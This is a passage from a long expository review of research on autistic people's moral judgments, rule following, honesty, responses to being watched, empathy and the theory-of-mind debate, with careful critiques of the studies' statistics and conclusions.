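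Among the non-autistic people, those with more alexithymia found it more acceptable to say things that would frighten, anger, sadden or disgust someone. The correlation between alexithymia and atypical judgments was 0.72 in this group and −0.05 in the autistic group. Alexithymia scores varied less among the autistic people, which tends to weaken a correlation, but that alone would have reduced 0.72 only to about 0.55. Brewer and colleagues suggest that non-autistic people judge a remark by their feelings about it and misjudge it when they cannot identify those feelings, while autistic people may rely on learned norms.

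This partly conflicts with Patil and colleagues' finding that alexithymia did matter within their autistic group. The difference in tasks may explain the conflict, since a learned rule is easier to apply to threatening remarks than to runaway trolleys. Both groups were also small. Both studies found that autistic people's judgments are ordinary on average, and both suggest that researchers who don't measure alexithymia may attribute its effects to autism.

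Rajerison and colleagues tested whether autistic people deliberate more about moral problems. Their six dilemmas included the switch and push versions of the trolley problem, and the Heinz dilemma, in which a man must decide whether to steal a drug for his dying wife. Participants answered some questions immediately and others after 20 seconds of reflection. Autistic and non-autistic participants mostly made the same decisions, except in their immediate answers to the Heinz dilemma. This is consistent with the finding that autistic people do about as well on reflection puzzles as others of similar ability.

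Even a large difference on these dilemmas would be weak evidence of indifference to norms, because pushing violates a norm against killing but may follow a norm of saving as many people as possible. Someone could choose to push whether they cared about all six people or none of them. Patil and colleagues therefore use "utilitarian" to describe the answer and make no claim about the motive behind it.

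### Explaining why something is wrong

Larger differences appear when people have to give reasons. In the study by Rajerison and colleagues, autistic and non-autistic adults justified their answers differently on four of the six dilemmas. Autistic children also tend to judge as other children do but explain themselves differently. According to *Moral Foundations Theory Among Autistic and Neurotypical Children*, they more often repeat the story they just heard or give a short, concrete reason.

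In *The Understanding of Wrongfulness by Autistic Individuals in the Criminal Justice System*, Kernahan and colleagues (2025) asked 55 autistic and 57 non-autistic adults to read about criminal acts and explain why each was or was not wrong. Some versions of the stories stated the offender's intention and the harm done, and others left them out. The researchers gave higher scores to answers that said more about intention and harm.

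Autistic participants scored lower overall. The gap narrowed when the story stated the harm, so some of it seems to come from not inferring unstated consequences. Difficulty in understanding other minds did not explain the gap when the harm was left unstated, although the researchers had expected it to. They suggest that autistic people may not consider intention or harm when engaging in illegal activity.

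That suggestion goes well beyond the evidence. The score measures how much a person says about intention and harm, not whether the person thinks the crime is wrong. Someone who answers "it's theft, and theft is illegal" mentions neither and would presumably score low, despite condemning the act. The study does suggest that a judge or police officer who expects to hear about the victim could mistake a brief, rule-based answer for a lack of concern.

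### What autistic people say matters

Dilemmas and crime stories cover a narrow part of morality. Greenberg and colleagues studied a wider range of it using moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt helped develop. According to the theory, people build their moral codes on five kinds of concern. Care means concern for the vulnerable and a dislike of harm. Fairness means treating people justly and giving them what they are owed. Loyalty means putting one's group first, Authority means respecting leaders and order, and Sanctity means keeping some things pure. Loyalty, Authority and Sanctity are called the binding foundations because they help hold groups together.

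The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures all five. People rate from 0 to 5 how relevant considerations such as whether someone suffered emotionally are when they decide what is right. They also say how much they agree with statements such as "I would call some acts wrong on the grounds that they are unnatural".

In their first dataset, Greenberg and colleagues compared 307 adults who reported an autism diagnosis with 415 non-autistic adults, analysing women and men separately. Autistic men did not differ significantly from non-autistic men on any of the five foundations. Autistic women did not differ significantly from non-autistic women on Care, but they scored higher on Fairness and lower on Loyalty and Authority. Each of these three differences was roughly a third of a standard deviation, as estimated from the test statistics.

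The paper's abstract states these results more broadly. It says that autistic people scored lower on Loyalty, Authority and Sanctity, but only autistic women did, and only on Loyalty and Authority. It also says that autistic people were more likely to favour Fairness over Care. Autistic women and men both scored higher on Fairness than on Care, but so did non-autistic men. Only non-autistic women scored higher on Care.

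The results also don't show that autism affects moral concerns only in women. The study included only 142 autistic and 116 non-autistic men, so differences as large as the women's would have had about a 60% to 80% chance of reaching significance. The difference between autistic and non-autistic men on Fairness came fairly close to significance (p = 0.08), and the researchers did not test whether the sexes differed from each other.

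Loustau, Dungan and Young (2024), in *Reduced Reporting of Social Comparison Emotions and Valuation of Group-Based Morals*, found a similar pattern. They first gave the questionnaire to 18 autistic and 44 non-autistic adults in Boston. The autistic group gave less weight to the binding foundations, so Loustau and colleagues registered that prediction in advance and tested it online with 205 autistic and 238 non-autistic adults. (The autistic group in the online study included people who were awaiting a diagnosis or who identified as autistic without one.)

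The prediction held in both studies, but the difference was much smaller in the second. Adjusted for age, gender and political views, autistic people's scores on the binding foundations were 0.63 points lower in the first study and 0.24 points lower in the second, on a six-point scale. In the larger study, they scored 0.16 points higher on Fairness and did not differ significantly on Care. They reported less pleasure at a rival's misfortunes only in the first study, and less envy of a rival's success only in the second.

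Lower binding scores are the best evidence in this research that autistic people give some norms less weight. Loustau and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Autistic people may pay less attention to who belongs to which group, which would make group loyalty less compelling. Or they may dislike ambiguity, and it is often harder to identify who was harmed by a breach of loyalty or purity than by a theft. If the second explanation is right, autistic people don't object to group norms themselves but want a clearer reason to follow them.

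Other evidence points the other way. *Moral Foundations Theory Among Autistic and Neurotypical Children* cites studies in which autistic young people put more emphasis on authority and rules, and less on abstract principles such as justice, than their peers did. Loustau and colleagues report that its own comparison of autistic and non-autistic children found similar scores across the foundations. Zalla also found that autistic adults judged disgusting acts as harshly as harmful ones, which is hard to reconcile with a weaker concern for purity. Age may explain some of the conflicting results, since children depend on adults' rules. The questionnaire also groups different attitudes under Authority, and a person could be strict about written rules but have little respect for rank.

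### Systemizing and moral concern

None of these group comparisons shows whether systemizing itself affects moral concern. Greenberg and colleagues first tested this with the 85 autistic and 173 non-autistic people in their first dataset who had completed the SQ and EQ questionnaires. Among the autistic people, higher SQ scores went with higher Fairness scores (r = 0.24). With 85 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.43, so the link may be very weak. Among the non-autistic people, the correlation was close to zero (r = −0.04).

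The results for Care give the everyday belief some support. Among the non-autistic people, higher SQ scores went with lower Care scores, with a correlation of −0.30, or −0.24 after adjusting for sex. Among the autistic people, the correlation was only −0.13 and not significant. So in this sample, the stereotype of the uncaring systemizer fitted the non-autistic people better than the autistic people.

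A second, much larger dataset gives a better estimate for the general population. In it, 7,595 people filled in the moral foundations questionnaire and short versions of the EQ and SQ on a research website. Their difference score, D, correlated at about −0.24 with Care in both sexes, so people whose systemizing was high relative to their empathizing gave less weight to Care. Because D combines the two traits, this correlation alone can't show whether systemizing itself is linked to lower Care.

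But D mixes the two traits, and the separate scores show which of them matters. SQ scores correlated with Care at only −0.09 among women and −0.04 among men. EQ scores correlated with it at 0.29 and 0.28. If two scores have equal spreads and are unrelated to each other, the correlation between their difference and a third score is

r(S − E, Care) = (r(S, Care) − r(E, Care)) / √2.

For women this gives (−0.09 − 0.29)/√2, or −0.27, and for men (−0.04 − 0.28)/√2, or −0.23. Both are close to the correlations that Greenberg and colleagues found. Empathizing contributes 0.29 of the 0.38 in the numerator for women and 0.28 of the 0.32 for men, so low empathizing accounts for roughly three quarters of the link between D and Care among women and seven eighths among men.

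A woman who scores two standard deviations above average on D, about where Extreme Type S begins, has a predicted Care score 0.48 standard deviations below average (2 × −0.24). On a bell curve, that is near the 32nd percentile, so about 68 women in 100 would score higher. If we know only that she scores two standard deviations above average on the SQ, her predicted Care score is just 0.18 standard deviations below average, near the 43rd percentile. For a man with an equally high SQ score, it is near the 47th. These predictions are averages, and individuals vary widely around them. SQ scores account for less than 1% of the variation in Care in either sex.

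The other foundations show even less sign of an effect. SQ scores correlated with Fairness at −0.02 among women and 0.02 among men, and their correlations with Loyalty and Authority were just as close to zero. D had a negligible correlation with Loyalty and Authority, and only a tiny one with Sanctity among women (−0.06). These results contradict another statement in the abstract, that people with a systemizing profile scored lower on the binding foundations. If autistic people do give those foundations less weight, an interest in systems is therefore unlikely to be the reason. The results also show that empathizing types scored higher on Fairness than systemizing types, although the paper's discussion section says the reverse.

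Greenberg and colleagues then separated the two kinds of empathy, using data from 1,271 people who had completed a further questionnaire. Affective empathy was by far the strongest predictor of Care, with standardised weights of 0.52 for women and 0.56 for men. (A weight of 0.52 means that a person one standard deviation higher in affective empathy is predicted to be 0.52 standard deviations higher in Care, if the other scores are equal.) Affective empathy was also the only significant positive predictor of Fairness. Among men, systemizing still had a small negative weight for Care (−0.14) after the researchers took empathy into account.

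Part of the link between empathy and Care may come from similar questionnaire items. The empathy questionnaire covers tender feelings towards those less fortunate, and the Care items cover whether suffering matters to the respondent. People who describe themselves as kind will tend to agree with both. This overlap could make empathy look more important to morality than it is, but it cannot explain why SQ scores were so weakly related to all five foundations.

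The differences in politics were larger. Among people of Extreme Type S, 10% of women and 17% of men called themselves libertarians, compared with almost nobody of Extreme Type E. In a further sample of 805 people, D also correlated at about 0.2 with support for economic liberty, the view that people should keep what they earn and run their lives without government direction. SQ scores alone again had no significant correlation with it. Libertarians reject some social constraints, but they accept the demanding norm that people may do as they like as long as they respect the equal freedom of others. Most people of Extreme Type S were liberals, as were three quarters of the whole sample. The paper's conclusion mentions autistic people's "attraction to libertarian politics", but the researchers never asked the autistic participants about their politics.

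All of these questionnaire results depend on how people describe themselves. Autistic people's descriptions of their own thinking do not match their performance on reasoning puzzles, so their accounts of what guides their moral judgment may also be inaccurate. Like the 2018 survey of cognitive types, these samples leave out many autistic people with intellectual disability. People with similar scores may also behave differently. Greenberg and colleagues point out that men and women make similar moral judgments but often differ in conduct, such as committing violence or looking after elderly parents.

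## Do autistic people break rules or ignore norms more often?

People can call an act wrong without giving anything up, so their moral judgments are weak evidence of what they do when they could gain by breaking a norm. A few experiments have put real money at stake. Some also varied whether anyone was watching, which helps distinguish people who care about a norm from people who care about being seen to follow it.

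### Money for a bad cause

In *Right Temporoparietal Junction Underlies Avoidance of Moral Transgression in Autism Spectrum Disorder* (2021), Hu, Pereira and colleagues showed 256 offers to each of 20 autistic and 28 non-autistic people in Brazil, aged 14 to 25. In half of the offers, participants could give up one to eight reais so that a charity for children's education would receive 4 to 32. In the other half, they could earn one to eight reais, but 4 to 32 would also go to "No Dogs and Cats", which aims to clean up the streets by exterminating stray animals. If they refused, no money changed hands. At the end, the researchers picked one offer at random and carried it out, so any choice could have real consequences. For half the offers of each kind, participants knew that someone they had just met was watching their choices from the control room.

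Both groups strongly disapproved of the bad cause. On a scale from 0 to 10, the autistic participants rated it 0.0 on average and the others 0.3, so those who took the money knew they were supporting a cause they considered bad.

The autistic participants refused more than 85% of the offers to profit from it. In private, their odds of refusing (the chance of refusing divided by the chance of accepting) were about 64 times those of the non-autistic participants. The sample was so small that the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to more than 1,000. Even a ratio of 3 is substantial, equivalent to refusing three quarters of the offers instead of half. In front of the witness, the estimated ratio was about 10 and no longer statistically significant. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they accepted a loss to help the children's charity.

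The stakes were low, however. Eight reais were worth about $1.60, and people who turn that down might not turn down a month's rent.

Hu and colleagues also modelled how participants weighed the sums. In the model that fitted best, the value of privately accepting an offer that helps the bad cause is

V = a × (own gain) + b × (the cause's gain),

where refusing has a value of zero, and people are more likely to accept the higher V is. Among non-autistic participants, a averaged 0.9 and b averaged −4.9. Among autistic participants, the averages were −9.3 and −11.5. Taken literally, the negative value of a means that the autistic participants liked an offer less the more it paid them, as if the money itself were dirty. But someone who refuses nearly every offer reveals little about how much each sum mattered, so this weight may be little more than the refusals in another form.

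Participants made these choices in a brain scanner. Activity in the right temporoparietal junction, a region involved in thinking about other minds, tracked the difference between the charity and the bad cause less closely in the autistic group. The autistic participants' choices suggest that they cared more about which cause they were helping, though someone who saw only the scans might infer the opposite.

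### Being watched

The witness slightly raised the non-autistic participants' odds of making the moral choice, by a factor of 1.16, which would take a 50% chance to about 54%. The autistic participants' choices did not change significantly.

Izuma, Matsumoto and colleagues (2011), in *Insensitivity to social reputation in autism*, had already found this contrast in donations to UNICEF. Wright (2011), in *Peer pressure*, describes how 10 autistic and 11 non-autistic people each received $45 and considered 50 requests to donate some of it. Some requests were good value, such as paying $4 for UNICEF to receive $16, and others were poor value, such as paying $16 for it to receive $4. In another round, the researchers told participants that because of a computer error, someone would have to watch and record their choices. The non-autistic people accepted more requests when observed, and those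 who had given least changed the most. The autistic people gave slightly less than the non-autistic people when unobserved, and did not give more when observed.

Both groups did better on an attention test when someone was watching, so the autistic participants had noticed the observer. Ralph Adolphs, who led the research, concluded in a Caltech announcement that thinking about what another person thinks of us "seems to be completely lacking in individuals with autism".

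That is a very strong conclusion to draw from 10 people, and a later experiment counts against it. In *Reputation management* (2013), Cage and colleagues also found that autistic adults gave no more to charity when observed. But some participants could give money to the observer, who would later have a chance to give something back. Here autistic adults did give more when watched, although the increase was smaller than among non-autistic adults. They could evidently think about their reputation when they had a reason to. Cage and colleagues suggest that the increase was smaller because autistic adults expected less in return.

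Results for children are less consistent. In *Reputation Management in Children on the Autism Spectrum*, autistic children gave an anonymous player fewer points when someone watched them, while being watched did not affect how many points non-autistic children gave. When the researchers put the children's reputations at risk more openly, some autistic children protected theirs, and the two groups did not differ.

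Together, the experiments by Hu and Izuma suggest that autistic people are less influenced than others by being watched, but no less influenced by moral rules. If so, their good behaviour is somewhat better evidence of conscience than other people's, because less of it depends on being seen.

Hu's experiment tested a rule against profiting from harm. People disagree more about how generous they should be, and studies of generosity in autistic people have conflicting results. *Reduced social preferences in autism* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2012) found that 16 autistic adults donated less of their money to 50 charities than non-autistic adults did, with the largest gap for charities that help people.

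*Increased prosocial value orientation in autistic adults* (Forbes, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) found the reverse when the recipients were individuals. The researchers asked 37 autistic and 38 non-autistic adults to divide money between themselves and each of six people, ranging from the person they felt closest to to a complete stranger. They converted the choices into an angle, which is 45 degrees if both people receive equal amounts on average and smaller if the participant keeps more. For the closest person, both groups averaged about 40 degrees. For someone whose name they could not remember, the autistic group averaged 20 degrees and the non-autistic group 8, a standardised difference of 0.78. For a complete stranger, the standardised difference was 0.52, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

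Forbes and colleagues suggest that autistic people apply fairness norms more consistently, whoever the other person is. They checked whether the autistic participants were just repeating the same response and found no sign of it. Two earlier studies of adults, in Japan and Germany, had similar results, but a study of autistic adolescents and young adults found that they were less generous towards people close to them.

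### Inflexible or principled?

Hu and colleagues describe the autistic participants as "more inflexible when following a moral rule". They suggest that autistic people judge the harm done by their actions more severely, adopt a rule of never serving a bad cause, and find it hard to adjust when the rule goes against their own interests. They also consider whether the refusals came from a general tendency towards repetitive behaviour, but note that this does not easily explain why the same people accepted about 60% of the offers involving the charity.

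On the website NeuroClastic, an autistic writer objected that the researchers had made integrity look like a symptom. The version of the paper quoted there said that autistic people "suffer an undue concern" about ill-gotten gains, which the published version changed to "increased concern". The writer argued that the non-autistic participants could just as well be said to underestimate the harm they were doing. Caldwell-Harris and Schwartz (2023) likewise complain in *Why Autistic Sociality is Different* that Hu and colleagues treated an admirable resistance to bribery as a deficit.

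The critics are right that the experiment doesn't show the refusals to be excessive, since the only reason to accept was a little pocket money. To find out whether autistic people are inflexible, researchers would need to test cases with a good reason to bend the rule. For example, they could offer a deal that gives the animal-killing group 4 reais but pays the participant enough to rescue a hundred dogs. Someone who cares about the purpose of the rule might accept, while someone who follows it rigidly would refuse, although some moral philosophers would refuse too. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, rigid and principled people would behave the same way, and neither would be indifferent to the norm.

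### Going along with the group

In a classic test of conformity, people judge the lengths of lines after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. In a version by Yafai and colleagues, reviewed by Caldwell-Harris and Schwartz, autistic children followed the wrong majority much less often than other children did. But when Lazzaro and colleagues asked adults whether they had seen certain words before, autistic participants changed their answers to match four other people's as often as non-autistic participants did.

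Caldwell-Harris and Schwartz think both results could reflect sensible choices. A child who can see the lines doesn't need other people's opinions, but an adult who is unsure of a memory has good reason to trust four witnesses. On this explanation, autistic people are not resisting groups in general. Resisting a wrong majority is also a poor sign of indifference to norms, because the child who names the right line is following a norm of telling the truth.

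Copying pointless actions may be more relevant to conventions. Children who watch an adult open a box often imitate every step, including taps that do nothing. Marsh and colleagues found that autistic children did this less, and attributed the difference to social difficulties. Caldwell-Harris and Schwartz think it reflects a logical approach to reaching a goal. Either way, a child who skips steps with no visible purpose may also fail to learn some customs that seem to have no purpose, and would then break them unknowingly.

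Caldwell-Harris and Schwartz also offer the broader explanation that autistic people tend to care less about social status. This includes paying less attention to who ranks above whom, having less interest in rising, and feeling uncomfortable with hierarchy. Caring less about status would help explain why being watched by a stranger changes autistic people's behavior so little, since they would have less to gain from making a good impression. It could also explain why some autistic people break conventions that mainly signal rank. One forum user they quote says that "It's just what we do" is not a good enough reason to do something.

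They found no research that tested this proposal directly. They based it on memoirs, advice books, forum posts and TikTok videos, and people who write about disliking hierarchy may not be typical. They acknowledge that some autistic people want to join the military and seem comfortable with its ranks, and that workers on general employment forums also complain about hierarchy and senseless rules. They suggest a more deliberative style of thinking as one cause, but the better studies of reflection found no such difference in performance.

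The same paper also reviews interviews with autistic adolescents, which show that the same behaviour can have different motives. Many of the adolescents said they did not want to be "cool". Some did not understand the rules of being cool or found them too unpredictable, while others understood them but preferred to be true to themselves. Only the second group could count as indifferent to the rules, and even they were acting on a value of their own.

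Caldwell-Harris and Schwartz propose testing their idea with stories in which status and conscience conflict. In one, a member of a sorority, a social club for female students, sees senior members humiliating a new recruit and can either comfort the recruit or stay in favour with the seniors. Caldwell-Harris and Schwartz predict that autistic people would be more likely to help the recruit.

### Lying

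*Differences in naturalistic deception between autistic and neurotypical individuals* (Bharadwaj, Sweller and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 16 studies of lying in lifelike situations, with 430 autistic and 430 non-autistic participants in all, and pooled the results of 10. The autistic participants deceived less in hide-and-seek tasks, in which players try to mislead someone about where an object is. The two groups did not differ significantly in temptation tasks. In a typical one, a researcher tells a child not to peek at a toy, leaves the room, and later asks whether the child peeked. These results do not support the common belief that autistic people cannot or will not lie.

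Temptation tasks test respect for norms better than hiding games do, because a child who denies peeking is covering up a broken rule. In hiding games, players are supposed to mislead the seeker, so those who do it less may just be worse at it. On the temptation tasks, autistic people were not clearly more or less honest than non-autistic people.

Studies of adults also give the stereotype only limited support. Blackhurst, Warmelink and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring lie frequency and emotional experiences of deceptive decision-making in autistic adults*, found that autistic and non-autistic adults reported lying about equally often. When they imagined specific situations, autistic adults said they would feel more guilt about lying and would be less likely to lie for a group they belonged to. This fits the lower scores on the Loyalty foundation in some questionnaire studies. *The Brunswik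 Lens Model* describes a computer game in which players could win a prize by deceiving. Autistic adults chose to deceive as often as others and learned the patterns of deception faster.

Some of the honesty people see in autistic adults may come from difficulty with lying. In *Autistic adults’ inclination to lie in everyday situations*, autistic adults who thought they were bad at lying, or were slow at it, were less inclined to lie. But among both autistic and non-autistic adults, those who found lying more morally acceptable were also more inclined to lie.

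### When other people break the rules

In *Moral Foundations Theory Among Autistic and Neurotypical Children*, Dempsey and colleagues asked 25 autistic and 23 non-autistic children, aged 8 to 12, about harmless breaches of convention, such as eating soup with a fork or wearing pyjamas to school. If a child called an act bad, the researchers asked whether the person who did it should be punished. Autistic children said yes more often, but the difference fell short of statistical significance, and a larger study might not find it. Still, it is the opposite of what we would expect if autistic children were indifferent to conventions.

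It is easier to call for punishment than to act on it. Dempsey and colleagues describe another study in which non-autistic children aged 6 to 12 cooperated less with a partner who had behaved immorally, while autistic children cooperated just as much as before. The autistic children may have been more forgiving, may not have connected what the partner had done with the game they were playing, or may have thought they should cooperate whatever the partner was like.

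Clinicians report that many autistic people find it very distressing when others break rules. In *Moral distress and moral injury in the context of autism*, Al-Attar and Worthington (2024) propose that autistic people may be more prone to moral distress, the anxiety, anger or sadness that people feel when someone violates their moral beliefs. They suggest that autistic people feel this distress more easily, more intensely and for longer, and find it harder to put aside. These are hypotheses based on clinical experience and related research. Clinical experience may exaggerate the pattern, because people who aren't upset by broken rules have less reason to see a clinician.

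Two of the studies that Al-Attar and Worthington cite concern explicit rules. Huang and colleagues found that autistic drivers were less reckless and followed traffic rules more strictly, although Al-Attar and Worthington add that they may be prone to road rage. Oomen and colleagues found that worrying that others would ignore social distancing was a major source of stress for autistic people during the COVID-19 pandemic.

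Al-Attar and Worthington trace much of this distress to a need for order and predictability. Someone who wants rules kept because disorder frightens them has a different motive from someone who worries about the victims. But both care whether people follow the rules, and someone indifferent to norms would have no reason to be upset for either reason.

### Criminal convictions

In *Autism and Convictions for Violent Crimes*, Heeramun, Magnusson and colleagues (2017) used court records to follow 295,734 young people in Stockholm, 5,739 of whom had an autism diagnosis. At first, the autistic group's risk of a conviction for a violent crime appeared to be 1.39 times that of the others. After the researchers adjusted for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and conduct disorder, the autistic group's risk was slightly lower than that of the others, at 0.85 times.

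Adjusting for ADHD makes sense because ADHD is more common among autistic people and can make anyone impulsive enough to break a rule they care about. The adjustment for conduct disorder is harder to interpret. Clinicians diagnose the disorder from persistent aggression, theft and other serious rule-breaking, so adjusting for it removes some of the behaviour the study set out to measure. We therefore can't conclude from the adjusted figure that autistic people are more law-abiding, or from the unadjusted one that autism leads to crime.

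A conviction also depends on whether the police catch someone and how that person comes across in court, and it does not show why they broke the law.

Some trial lawyers have argued that autistic people are easily drawn into crime because they cannot tell what criminals intend. HealthDay's *No Evidence Adults With Autism Are More Vulnerable to Criminals, Study Finds* (2024) reports on an Australian study in which Neil Brewer and colleagues gave adults scenarios involving potential criminals. Most autistic adults reacted much like non-autistic adults, although a few may have been more likely to miss the warning signs.

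### Findings by kind of norm

The evidence varies considerably between kinds of norm. Audience pressure is one of the main reasons people follow norms, though it is not strictly a norm itself.

| Kind of norm | Findings about autistic people | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Moral rule | They refused to profit from a bad cause more often than others did (Hu and colleagues). They lied about as often in temptation tasks (Bharadwaj and colleagues). Results on generosity conflict. | Small samples, and low stakes in the experiment on the bad cause |
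| Written rule | Drivers kept more strictly to the rules of the road. Violent convictions were more common before adjustment for ADHD and conduct disorder, and slightly less common after it. | Few direct studies, and convictions do not reveal motives |
| Unstated convention | Children copied fewer pointless actions, but tended to want more punishment for harmless breaches. Some adolescents did not understand the rules of being "cool", and others rejected them. | The result on punishment was only a trend, and few studies separate not knowing from not caring |
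| Audience pressure | Adults gave no more to charity when watched (Izuma and colleagues), but did give more to an observer who could return the favour (*Reputation management*). Children followed a wrong majority less often, but adults did not in a memory test. | Very small samples, and different results for children |

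## Do autistic people lack empathy, and how do they differ from people with psychopathy?

Cognitive empathy lets someone recognize that a remark has hurt a friend, and affective empathy makes them feel sorry about it. The distinction matters here because many people assume that autistic people lack empathy and therefore care little about norms. A person who struggles only with cognitive empathy may hurt people without noticing and be upset to find out. A lack of affective empathy would be much closer to indifference, but the best-known psychological theory of autism is about cognitive empathy.

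### The theory-of-mind account of autism

In 1985, Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith acted out a scene with two dolls, Sally and Anne, for 20 autistic children. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks where she will look for the marble. To answer correctly, a child has to reason from Sally's false belief rather than from what they know themselves. Sixteen of the autistic children chose the box. Most of the non-autistic preschoolers and most of the children with Down syndrome chose the basket, although the autistic children had a higher average mental age. The researchers concluded that autism involves a specific difficulty with theory of mind, not just a general delay.

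Baron-Cohen later called this difficulty "mindblindness". LaCroix (2026) points out in *Autistic people are not mind blind* that one autistic child in five had passed the test, but Baron-Cohen still described mindblindness as "universal in applying to all individuals on the autistic spectrum". His group could maintain this because it had harder tests for people who passed the easy one. *The “Reading the Mind in the Eyes” Test* lists them by the age at which children usually pass. By about four, children understand that someone can hold a false belief, and by about six that someone can be wrong about what another person believes. By about nine, they recognise a faux pas, such as telling a friend that her new curtains are ugly. In other tests, people try to read subtle states of mind from a voice or a photograph of someone's eyes.

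The theory spread to textbooks, court cases and popular science. In *Empirical Failures of the Claim*, Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019) report that more than three quarters of the top 500 articles on autism and theory of mind in Google Scholar asserted the deficit without offering original data. Some writers took the theory to extremes, including the philosopher David Livingstone Smith, who wrote that autistic people "live in a world in which nothing has a mind".

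### The case against it

Gernsbacher and Yergeau point out that children who are not autistic also fail the Sally–Anne test, including many who are deaf or blind or have a language impairment. The test question takes some grammar to understand, and in one study vocabulary predicted nearly three quarters of the variation in scores. In studies that compared autistic and non-autistic children, vocabulary predicted the result better than autism did. Difficulty with communication is part of the definition of autism, so the test may partly measure that difficulty. The blog series *Is there really no Theory of Mind deficit in autism?* replies that autistic children need considerably better language than other children to pass. If so, they may be using language to work out something that other children grasp more directly.

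Several of the founding results also failed to replicate. In a 1986 experiment, children arranged four pictures into a story. In one story, a girl puts down her teddy bear to smell a flower, a boy takes the bear behind her back, and she turns round with her mouth wide open. Autistic children scored 1.71 standard deviations lower than other children on stories like this. Gernsbacher and Yergeau found four teams that had repeated the experiment. None saw a significant difference, and the pooled gap was 0.04 standard deviations.

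A test called Strange Stories asks people to explain why a character lied, joked or spoke ironically. The original studies found a gap of 1.70 standard deviations between autistic and non-autistic people, but more than a dozen replications found an average gap of 0.23. Gernsbacher and Yergeau count this as a failure to replicate because the 99.9% confidence interval, a range of values compatible with the data, just includes zero. That standard is unusually demanding, and the 95% interval that psychologists normally use works out at roughly 0.08 to 0.38, which excludes zero. The replications suggest that a small gap exists, though the original studies greatly exaggerated it.

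These tests don't appear to measure a single ability, since scores on Strange Stories and the eyes test correlated at only 0.09 across 27 samples. They are also poor predictors of how people get on in everyday life. When Baron-Cohen's own group used machine learning on data from 395 autistic adults, theory-of-mind performance was associated only with language skill, and had no reliable link with empathy, autistic traits or symptom severity.

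If the tests don't measure one ability, both low and ordinary scores are poor evidence of whether autistic people have it. Studies that use other methods are therefore more informative. In one that Gernsbacher and Yergeau describe, autistic preschoolers understood what another person was trying to do and were motivated to help. In another, researchers secretly filmed autistic adults in conversation and found that they inferred their partner's thoughts and feelings as well as non-autistic adults did. Gernsbacher and Yergeau chose these studies to support their case, so we can't infer from them how common such results are.

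### What the defenders now claim

In *Autism and the Pseudoscience of Mind* (2026), LaCroix, a philosopher at Durham University, rejects two versions of the theory. The strong version is that autistic people lack a theory of mind, and the weak version is that they often have difficulty with it. He calls research on the weak version pseudoscience because he thinks its supporters stretch the definition of theory of mind or invent a harder test whenever a result goes against them.

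Baron-Cohen, Radecki and colleagues (2026), in *Do autistic people have degrees of disability in ‘theory of mind’?*, reply that LaCroix ignores a "staggering number of meta-analyses". Leslie and Frith, the other two researchers behind the 1985 experiment, are co-authors. The group now defends the claim that autistic people have, on average, "degrees of disability" in theory of mind, which is far more modest than universal mindblindness. A claim about averages is fairly easy to test, though LaCroix could call it another retreat.

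Pooled studies mostly support the idea that autistic people have more difficulty reading others' thoughts and feelings. The psychologist Alexander Wilson combined 33 papers, with over 3,000 people, on a test in which participants describe what some animated triangles are doing. Autistic people did moderately worse when the triangles seemed to be tricking or coaxing one another. They also did slightly worse on control animations without such interactions, so part of the gap probably has nothing to do with reading minds. In *Recognition of Emotions in Autism*, Uljarevic and Hamilton (2013) pooled 48 papers and found that autistic people were 0.80 standard deviations worse at recognising emotions. The gap fell to 0.41 when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish striking results.

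Even the blogger who wrote a series against Gernsbacher and Yergeau concedes that the picture-story result failed to replicate and that many autistic people pass the standard tests. But the blogger thinks the difficulties persist in real life, where people have to respond quickly and nobody spells out the question.

### Concern and distress

Affective empathy matters more for the question of indifference. *Empathy Impairment in Individuals With Autism Spectrum Conditions From a Multidimensional Perspective* (Song, Nie and colleagues, 2019) pooled 51 studies of 2,095 autistic and 2,869 non-autistic people. It analysed concern for a suffering person separately from sharing that person's emotion, and questionnaires separately from tasks in which people respond to a particular face, story or event. The table shows how far the autistic group's average was above or below the non-autistic group's,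 in standard deviations.

| Part of empathy | Questionnaires | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Working out what others think or feel | 1.03 lower | 0.62 lower |
| Concern for someone who is suffering | 0.51 lower | 0.43 lower |
| Sharing another person's emotion | 0.60 higher | 0.22 lower (not significant) |

The largest gaps were in cognitive empathy, but concern was also lower. This conflicts with the common summary, repeated by Greenberg and colleagues, that autistic people have "intact or elevated" affective empathy. Like Song's study, two later studies found lower affective empathy in autistic people. In *Impairment of affective and cognitive empathy in high functioning autism*, 34 autistic people had weaker responses than non-autistic people on both kinds of empathy. In *Empathy and Autism*, autistic people reported sharing other people's emotions less than non-autistic people did, by 0.51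 standard deviations for negative emotions and 1.03 for positive ones.

A gap of 0.51 is far too small to indicate an absence of concern. If the scores follow bell curves with equal spreads, a randomly chosen autistic person would report more concern than a randomly chosen non-autistic person about 36% of the time.

The higher score for sharing emotions comes mostly from a scale of "personal distress", which measures how uncomfortable people feel in tense or upsetting situations. Someone can be very uncomfortable without feeling what the other person feels, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean more shared emotion. Still, a person who finds other people's suffering hard to bear is not indifferent to it, even if they respond by leaving the room.

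*Empathy Measurement in Autistic and Non-autistic Adults*, a systematic review, warns that researchers have used insufficiently validated empathy questionnaires to characterise autistic people, and that group differences in scores may not reflect real differences in empathy. A stereotype may also shape the answers, as it may when autistic people rate their own intuition. Behavioural tasks avoid this problem but can also mismeasure empathy. For example, a toddler who freezes when an adult cries may get a low score for concern.

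### Does alexithymia explain the difference?

Geoffrey Bird and Richard Cook proposed in *Mixed Emotions* (2013) that the emotional difficulties researchers find in autistic groups come from alexithymia, not from autism itself. About half of autistic people have alexithymia, and about one in ten people generally. They argue that someone who can't tell whether they are anxious or sad will also find it hard to recognise these emotions in others or share them. If they are right, autistic people without alexithymia will respond much as others do, and non-autistic people with alexithymia will have the difficulties usually blamed on autism.

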